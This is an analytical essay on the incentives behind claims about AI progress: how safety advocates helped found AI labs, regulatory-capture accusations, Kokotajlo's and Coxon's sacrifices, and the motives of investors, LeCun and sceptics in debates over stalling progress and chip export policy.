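There is much better evidence that safety advocates helped to create the companies they fear. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces the leading companies back to the movement. Peter Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Tallinn also invested early. Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the founders of OpenAI. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference months before founding the company. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic when he was effective altruism's second-largest donor. From 2015 to 2022, the movement's leaders also invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

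Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Salon article, says that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded. Hassabis then went back to Thiel's mansion with him, asked for money and got $1.85 million. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who complains about the race, but Altman's account fits the rest of the history.

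A warning could have this effect by convincing someone that superhuman AI is possible and that whoever builds it will decide humanity's future. He concludes that somebody will build it eventually and that careful people should do it first, so he starts a company. Others distrust him and start their own. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he had helped to set up a company to build it. Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic in 2026, where he said staff understood the stakes but believed that "no one else will act responsibly". This reasoning persuades only people who believe the warning, so the advocates' sincerity does not prevent the effect and may strengthen it.

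Landau-Taylor accuses the advocates of ignoring an obvious danger. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them then the head of MIRI, why their campaign would not inspire people to build AI faster. He writes that both knew the argument and agreed that this could well happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. If his memory is accurate, they knowingly took a risk. That is a serious criticism, but a different one from saying that they wanted the companies to prosper. He also reports that leading advocates have since regretted their part, and Torres calls the result inadvertent.

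Neither critic can show how much difference the advocates made. Torres finds it plausible that there would be no race to build AGI without them. That seems too strong, since Baidu's researchers were finding the benefits of scale in 2017 and large companies had ordinary commercial reasons to pursue them. The advocates probably had more influence on who entered the race, and when, than on whether there was one.

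This recruiting effect requires only that people think superhuman AI is possible and immensely powerful, not that they expect it by 2028, though a near date probably makes joining more attractive. Landau-Taylor himself observes that the movement's leading thinkers, including Yudkowsky, are not strongly committed to short timelines, and that the confidence in them comes from their followers. In 2022 prominent advocates began to criticise the companies publicly, and inviting them to recruit became contentious, though it did not stop entirely. If the leaders had wanted to recruit builders, they would have kept courting the companies and told audiences that scaling was a good bet.

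### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Complying with regulation often costs a company about the same whatever its size. If a licence for AI development cost $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $20 million would spend half. An established company might therefore support rules it disliked, since they would hurt its smaller rivals more.

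In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* pointed out that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war and pandemics. In the same article, Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said more cautiously that AI safety advocates might be "unintentionally aiding" big companies.

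In September 2026 the accusation returned in a harsher form. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that AI's boosters saw Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as part of a plot to win global regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said that he had decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and safety advocates for advice, after which they quickly spread his posts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, accepted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear was sincere, but thought an organised network had stage-managed the announcement.

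Others who attacked the warnings that month made accusations that don't depend on the big companies gaining anything. According to The Free Press Journal, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Whether safety rules favour big companies depends on how governments write them. Licences for every developer would hurt small firms most. Rules that apply only above a certain level of spending or computing power would exempt those firms, as Coefficient Giving's spokesman argued in 2023. Such thresholds make sense only while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive, which gives people who favour them a reason to insist that scaling still works. If cheap models became equally dangerous, a safety advocate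 would have to choose between regulating small developers and leaving the danger unaddressed. A lobbyist for the big companies would want to regulate small developers whether or not their models were dangerous.

The companies' spending does not show a common plan. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He reportedly withdrew his support a year later, after a backlash. A company president who expected strict rules to protect his business would hardly have made that promise. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backs the committee, but Ng's argument would predict this, because the firm invests in young companies. Anthropic, however, gave its $20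 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards. The regulatory argument therefore remains plausible for Anthropic, although a company that sincerely feared AI would make the same gift.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, if they refused, it threatened to take back shares they had already earned or to make those shares unsellable. The shares were often worth millions of dollars.

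Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. simeon_c, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed that safety funders reward him, partly to encourage others to do the same. When another user asked how much he had given up, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He then clarified that he had given up $85 for every $15 the family had left. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but did not yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

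Kokotajlo may not have lost the money. Getahun reported for Business Insider that after the news site Vox revealed the policy, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he had not known about it. The company then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any equity they had already earned, and would not, whether or not they had signed. But Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused, and his sincerity should be judged by what he expected at the time. If funders had taken up simeon_c's proposal, more people might have refused to sign, but each refusal would have been weaker evidence of conviction.

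Coxon gave up less than some headlines suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and he has not disclosed what they are worth. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, he stood to profit from his own warning.

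At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Robert Reich pressed Coxon on this. Coxon called the shares "blood money" but said he liked money and would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations, without saying which. Some of those groups may already have an interest in the companies' success, because the next wave of safety funding depends on the companies' share listings, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

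Kokotajlo's refusal is the stronger evidence of sincerity, since he risked most of what his family had before he had a public following. Coxon gave up a well-paid job and shares he had not yet earned, which would be a large sacrifice for a message he did not believe, but he made his pledge only after public embarrassment. Both cases count against the idea that the two men spoke strategically to benefit the companies. They count much less against motivated reasoning, because people also make sacrifices for beliefs their friends share. Neither case shows whether the warnings helped the companies anyway.

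### The companies' calls for slower development

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of the leading companies endorsed some form of restraint. Amodei urged companies to pace their development, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, and Musk and Hassabis supported independent oversight and a slower pace. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

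Advertising explains this only in part. A chief executive who says that his product is too powerful to develop at full speed is praising it, but he is also inviting governments to delay the next one. Regulatory advantage is a better explanation if the limits apply to every company, because a general slowdown makes it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders. If the limits apply only to the most advanced models, the leaders have to wait while their rivals catch up. The recruitment argument implies nothing either way. The executives may also have been frightened, as Coxon says they are in private, or they may have noticed that most of the public wanted a slowdown and that agreeing in principle carried little risk.

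The companies' behavior when restraint is expensive will be more informative. The clearest case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement. The Standard reported that in November Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to begin it as early as 2027 and said the company should refuse. If Anthropic goes ahead while supporting limits on everyone else, the suspicion that it wants rules for commercial reasons will be much harder to dismiss.

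## Who gains when people believe that progress is stalling

Many who dispute the safety advocates' warnings also have money or careers at stake, though a stall in progress would suit some of them much better than others. Investors in AI companies would lose heavily if progress stopped. Researchers with a rival method could gain a great deal if people gave up on the leading one. The interests of those who criticize AI's existing harms depend only loosely on how fast it improves.

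### Investors, chip sellers and Leading the Future

American election law requires political committees to name their donors, so the opponents who spend money on elections are the easiest to study. Leading the Future, a network that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, began in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. Its committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of the filings, the network mainly wants a single federal law that would override stricter state laws.

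Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the network's lead committee took in $50.3 million in the last months of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million through their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the same amount. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the committee raised another $25 million in early 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. By November the network's committees had raised $80.8 million, about 93% of it from the firm's founders and the Brockmans.

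The filings may be incomplete. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, and one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The pledge Brockman later dropped was for a further $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Donors like these also have political interests besides AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

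The network's largest single target was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. It spent about $8 million against him in the June primary. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps fund, spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked AI.

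NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's total spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million. Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of Public First's 17. Many of the 41 were in safe seats, so Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence. Public First also got much of its money from the industry. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of what Public First's bipartisan committee raised that spring.

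If legislators believed that AI had nearly stopped improving, they would feel less urgency about regulating it, which is what Leading the Future wants. But if that belief became widespread, the AI investments of the group's donors would lose value. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of AI shares, strict rules would cut their value by 10%, and a widespread belief that progress had stalled would cut it by half. Even if that belief prevented the rules, the fund would lose $500 million to avoid losing $100 million.

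The donors do best if people expect AI to keep improving at a manageable pace and to make a lot of money. Andreessen's public position is close to this. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, and that fears of human extinction were overblown. Someone who expected AI to stall would have little reason to say that it will save the world. WVIA counts him among those who want to accelerate AI. After GPT-5, Sacks and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan likewise disputed the prospect of imminent superhuman AI, which is different from saying that AI had stopped improving.

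Nvidia has a further interest because it wants to sell chips to China. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. If people believed that scaling had hit a wall, the case for such controls would weaken, but Nvidia's other customers would also have a reason to buy fewer chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has used an argument that avoids this problem. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, which implies that the chips are worth having. He has also opposed a slowdown and called for light regulation. These positions would not make sense if he wanted people to think that scaling was over.

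### Yann LeCun and rival research programmes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would gain much more directly if scaling stalled. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money and named Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. Nvidia was therefore backing a rival to its biggest customers' methods, which makes sense for a company that sells chips to anyone who needs a lot of computing.

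Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, learn mainly from text. LeCun wants to build "world models", which would learn from video, sound and other data to predict the results of an action, so that a system could compare several actions before choosing one. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a simplified description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. Given a video of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, such a system should predict that the ball will fall, but need not predict every pixel of its shadow.

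AMI is worth much less if language models can reach human-level intelligence without it. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that "literally hundreds of billions" were invested in an industry that was counting on language models to reach that level. If investors moved 1% of $200 billion to other approaches, they would supply about twice what AMI has raised. Anyone with an alternative research programme could benefit in the same way, including Ilya Sutskever's company and university laboratories that cannot afford giant models. According to Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun has advised graduate students not to work on language models because companies already have enormous resources for it. That advice is sensible even if scaling works, since students with little computing power are unlikely to outdo a company like Google.

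LeCun's claim is narrower than most headlines suggest. He calls language models a "dead end" only as a route to superintelligence and accepts that they are useful, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. At Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he said in September 2026 that language models were very limited and not a viable path to intelligence like ours. He also claimed that Amodei's warnings were partly an attempt to look ethical, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), and pointed to the role of effective altruist money in financing Anthropic. Two months later, he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) contrasts this accusation with Amodei's statement that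 Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models.

LeCun's claim that language models lack a route to human-level intelligence helps him by making his company, AMI, look necessary and Amodei's fears look silly. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But his claim about language models cannot be the whole basis of that optimism. If AMI succeeds, it will have found such a route, and he would need some other reason to think the result safe.

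LeCun held this view before he had a company to promote. He argued for it at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he said that many people there would have liked him to keep quiet, but that his "integrity as a scientist" did not allow it. His company seems to have grown out of his opinion, which is strong evidence that he believes what he says. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because JEPA is his own idea and he was attached to it as a scientist before anyone invested in it. In June 2026 he also warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). A crash would probably make it harder for AMI to raise money too, so that warning does not serve his interests particularly well.

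### Critics of hype

Some critics earn part of their living from scepticism. Gary Marcus writes a newsletter and published *Taming Silicon Valley* in 2024. That year the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, published *AI Snake Oil*, and in 2025 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. Such writers gain readers and speaking invitations when AI disappoints, and would look foolish if it did everything its makers promised. People who write books about superhuman AI have the opposite incentive.

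After GPT-5 came out, Marcus told The New Yorker that he did not hear many companies say that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, although the newer models scored better on tests. He was talking about usefulness, so someone could accept every test result and still agree with him. But Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, reported the remark under the line "Progress is slowing down to a crawl", a much stronger claim that suited critics of hype.

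Critics can reply that they have lost more than they have gained from their scepticism. Wilkins writes that Marcus's views made him a "pariah" among AI enthusiasts. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI was about six times as large. Someone who wanted money would have done better to stay at Google or to measure AI progress. The argument is weaker for reputation, because a critic who loses standing with AI researchers may gain it with journalists and the public, and may then find it embarrassing to change his mind.

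### Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Gebru and others who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions have a different quarrel with safety advocates, with whom they compete, or believe they compete, for grants and government attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some safety advocates have encouraged this rivalry. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

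Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI causing a catastrophe, the harm it does now or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper's style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how serious those outcomes would be.

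Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used that scale. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. In the third experiment, people in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

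In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result fell just short of conventional statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about biased algorithms or lost jobs, but they did not test the effect of years of such headlines.

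The survey results also don't show whether institutions get distracted, which is the critics' main complaint. Survey participants can worry about two things at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose what to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, also distinguishes individuals from institutions and treats the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as unsettled.

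For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by main subject. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics. Ethics researchers did lose their lead in conference papers, but the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers must have at least doubled. Paper counts also cannot show whether a foundation that paid for safety research would otherwise have paid for studies of discrimination.

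The two fields do study different things. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro also found that most AI companies' published safety policies set limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, with Nvidia's and Cohere's as exceptions. This supports part of the critics' complaint, since a company that adopts such a policy can claim to address AI's dangers while ignoring those Gebru studies.

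In Washington, the rivalry has been weaker than either side's rhetoric suggests. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft law that would have made the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against one of the draft's sponsors. The advertisements linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and left out the draft's benefits for safety. Leicht, who liked the draft, says safety advocates deliberately opposed it because they expected a better deal later and had committed to a broad alliance with child-safety campaigners and trade unions. Whether or not the opposition was justified, a group worried about catastrophe campaigned on present harms and opposed a draft that offered some protection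 against catastrophe.

Critics who focus on present harms do not need progress to stall to make their case, because a biased hiring system does as much damage whether or not its successor is better. A stall would still help them dismiss a competitor's subject as science fiction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper in this tradition, called fear of extinction "speculative ideology" because nobody had yet observed AI improving itself. Its data ended in 2025, before METR estimated that AI's help with research accounted for most of a sharp acceleration at Anthropic. That estimate weakens the paper's argument, although METR was not describing a runaway process.

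### Betting against AI shares

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the best-known bet against AI shares. In November 2025 his fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed that it had held put options on Nvidia and Palantir at the end of September. Put options gain value when the share price falls. Burry then argued publicly that big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that their AI chips would stay useful for too long, given how quickly Nvidia released better ones. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumptions matched how long the chips lasted in practice. Burry soon closed the fund to outside investors and started a paid newsletter.

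Like Leopold Aschenbrenner, Burry had bet money on his opinion and stood to profit if others came to share it. But his argument partly depends on AI continuing to improve, since old chips lose value fastest when new ones are much better.

### Which wall suits each group

Investors and chip sellers will probably deny that AI will suddenly take off or escape control, and avoid saying that more computing power no longer improves AI. They are tempted to emphasize different things to different audiences. If an investor told a Senate committee that progress is gradual, and told his own backers the same week that AI will transform every industry by 2030, that would be one sign that his statements were strategic.

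LeCun and others with rival methods benefit if people believe that language models have hit a limit but other approaches have not. If AI as a whole seemed to have stalled, they would struggle to get funding too. They also have reason to claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, rather than that they can't learn a particular skill, because each new success then shows only that the models are useful, which LeCun has never denied. This makes the claim hard to disprove until a language model can do everything people can, so it would mean more if he named in advance some tasks that such models will never manage.

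Critics of hype should gain most from the belief that AI has stalled in reliability and everyday usefulness, and they can point to such a stall even when test scores are rising. Critics of present harms gain less from the belief in any kind of stall. They can even argue that AI is becoming more powerful, since a system that screens millions of job applicants matters more than one that nobody uses, but they have a reason to insist that superhuman AI is far off.

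People who bet against AI shares need the companies' profits to disappoint before their options expire or their investors lose patience, so they might be expected to predict an earlier disappointment than anyone else. One of them could be right about Nvidia's share price in a year when AI improved faster than ever, and journalists would probably still count him among the people who had said that AI progress was stalling.

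## How the expected pace of progress is used in policy arguments

People with no shares, grants or research programme at stake can still want AI progress to be fast or slow, because one or the other helps the argument for a policy they already favour. A campaigner who wants to pause AI development has an easier case to make if dangerous AI is two years away than if it is twenty, while an official who dislikes regulation would prefer the longer timeline.

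### From a date to a policy

The argument for acting quickly starts with the claim that within about three years AI will be able to do something very dangerous, such as design new weapons or escape human control. A legislature can easily take that long to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. It would therefore have to start before anyone had seen the harm, and if it could not finish in time, a pause in development might be the only way to give it more time. The argument for restricting chip exports is similar. If computing power determines who builds the most powerful AI, and the contest will be over in three years, then a country only has to keep its best chips from its rivals for that long. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that superintelligence could be three to five years away if scaling laws keep holding, and that it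 would transform American strategy.

If progress is levelling off, the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusions. Lawmakers lose little by waiting to see which harms occur. A ban on chip sales to China costs American manufacturers money every year and gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, with no decisive moment to justify the ban.

People can reason from a belief about the pace of AI progress to a policy, but they can also start with the policy and look for a belief that supports it. The claim that superintelligence is far off helps people who want to sell chips to China, and the claim that it is near helps those who want to ban it. It is a warning sign if someone supported a policy before the evidence for it appeared, or still supports it after changing their view of the pace.

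### The reception of GPT-5 in Washington

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted his view of GPT-5 two days after its release, opening with the claim that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The full text, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct*, is more careful than people often suggest when they cite it as a declaration that AI had stalled.

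Sacks attacked the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. He acknowledged progress, citing "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance", and said that the situation "could change". The closest he came to describing a halt in progress was to call predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

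Read this way, the post is right about the facts but concludes too much from them. In the best-known scenario of a rapid take-off, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the leading company pulls away once AI can do most of the research needed to improve AI. Nobody claimed to have such a system in August 2025. The close race showed that no take-off had begun, but the people he was criticising already believed that. It was better evidence against the idea that one company would quickly get far ahead without AI that could do most of the research.

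Sriram Krishnan, his White House colleague, went further. He wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If "imminent" meant within six months or a year, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his claim, since it gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready. But one company's product could not prove anything about the next five years. Krishnan also called the idea harmful, which has no bearing on whether it is true, so this is at least a hint that he disliked its implications.

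In an essay for The New York Times, Gary Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was a reason to rethink government policies based on inflated expectations, and that AGI by 2027 now seemed a remote prospect. When asked online about longer periods, he suggested that AGI might be eight to fifteen years away. Readers of the essay could easily have concluded that governments need not prepare for AGI, but his own estimate could be a reason to start preparing at once.

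Safety advocates feared that officials would wrongly treat one poor launch as a forecast of AI progress. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* partly blamed OpenAI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing AI in steps gave people and institutions time to adjust. This works only if each release gives a fair impression of progress, but OpenAI had used the name GPT-5, which people associated with a huge leap, for a model that was a refinement. Transformer predicted that preparing for powerful AI would now seem less urgent, and worried that people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security".

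thezvi's post *GPT-5* described the same thing happening in Washington. It quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. It also quoted a Financial Times report that attributed to analysts the view that AGI was "no longer considered a risk" and that Washington had therefore turned to making American chips and models dominant abroad.

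thezvi objected that the report had the order of events wrong. The administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months. "We didn't strike the UAE deal because GPT-5 disappointed", he wrote, referring to an earlier agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The chronology supports him. The administration had repealed a set of worldwide limits on chip sales in May. In the week after GPT-5's release, news broke that President Trump would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, but a deal like that takes more than a few days to arrange. GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for what they were already doing. thezvi had a preferred policy as well, since he ended the post by calling export controls on China "still vital", but his claim that progress was continuing has held up better than Krishnan's.

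Sacks's later statements allow a further check, because progress sped up in 2026. That September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" which political actors had a reason to amplify before an election. He thought the companies could manage the risks and that China would race ahead if America paused. In November, after the Democrats won Congress, he predicted that they would create a federal department to approve the most advanced models. He said this would lead to a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a post on a partisan website that quotes his podcast at length.

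He argued in 2025, then, that AGI was overhyped and no emergency called for regulation, and in 2026 that superintelligence was too powerful for regulators to be trusted with it. His conclusion stayed the same while his description of the technology changed greatly, as one would expect if the conclusion came first. In his defence, he had said that things could change, and they did. He had also written in the 2025 post that the likeliest AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power used for censorship, so his main fear has been consistent. His opposition to regulation probably never depended on how fast AI was improving, so his statements about the pace of progress are a poor guide to it.

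Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* describes another tension. Sacks says that China is only three to six months behind and that regulation would throw away America's lead, yet he wants Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the sales, to be allowed to sell China all but its newest chips. The two positions are consistent if selling chips keeps Chinese companies from developing good ones of their own. But that benefit would take years to arrive, and a lead of three to six months matters most if the race will be over soon.

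### Chip exports if superintelligence is not imminent

Some people openly state their assumption about the pace of AI progress, which makes their argument easier to judge. In December 2025, Trump said his administration would approve sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that whether the decision was right depended on how close superintelligence was.

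The article traces US controls on chip exports to China back to a belief in scaling. The historian Chris Miller has said that the Biden administration imposed them in 2022 because its National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. After ChatGPT came out that November, many people thought superintelligence might be only a few years away. If so, delaying China even briefly could have given the United States a permanent advantage. The administration tightened the controls in 2023 and again in January 2025.

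According to the article, by February 2026 scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and Chinese companies were producing capable models with Chinese chips. On this view, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market without achieving much. The Trump administration had not removed every limit. It capped chip exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers, required checks against military use and took 25% of the price.

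The article's assumption about the pace of progress stopped holding when progress sped up later that year. By its reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for strict controls. Its argument that Chinese companies can manage without American chips is unaffected, because it does not depend on that pace.

Sullivan and his co-author, Tal Feldman, had set out the conditions more fully in Foreign Affairs in January, in an essay reprinted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked whether AI would reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals could easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China was really racing to build the most advanced models. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and the best policy differs among them. The table shows their view of chip controls in the four worlds where China is racing.

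| Can AI reach superintelligence? | Is it easy to catch up? | Controls on chip sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce them |
| Yes | Yes | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
| No | No | Still valuable, if they do not get in the way of spreading American AI abroad |
| No | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

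If AI levels off but catching up stays hard, Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls on chip sales. On their view, anyone who wants to drop the controls has to show that China can catch up despite them. Brookings tried to show this, but much of the public argument leaves this step out, so people dispute the pace of progress when they actually disagree about whether China can catch up. Sullivan also had an interest here, because he was defending controls he had helped to introduce. But he and Feldman described worlds in which those controls would fail, and advised governments to plan for all eight of the worlds they considered.

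If one kind of scaling stalls, that can be a reason for more regulation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, examined rules that apply to models based on how much computing was used to train them. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American order that Trump revoked in 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶. If pretraining stalls but companies find other ways to improve AI, as they did with reasoning models, dangerous systems could fall below such thresholds. Caputo concluded that regulators would need more transparency from companies and should monitor other inputs, such as the computing power used to run models.

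### What a failed alarm costs

Near dates are politically useful to safety advocates because busy legislators are more likely to make time for a danger with a near deadline. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded that action could not wait until 2027 and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

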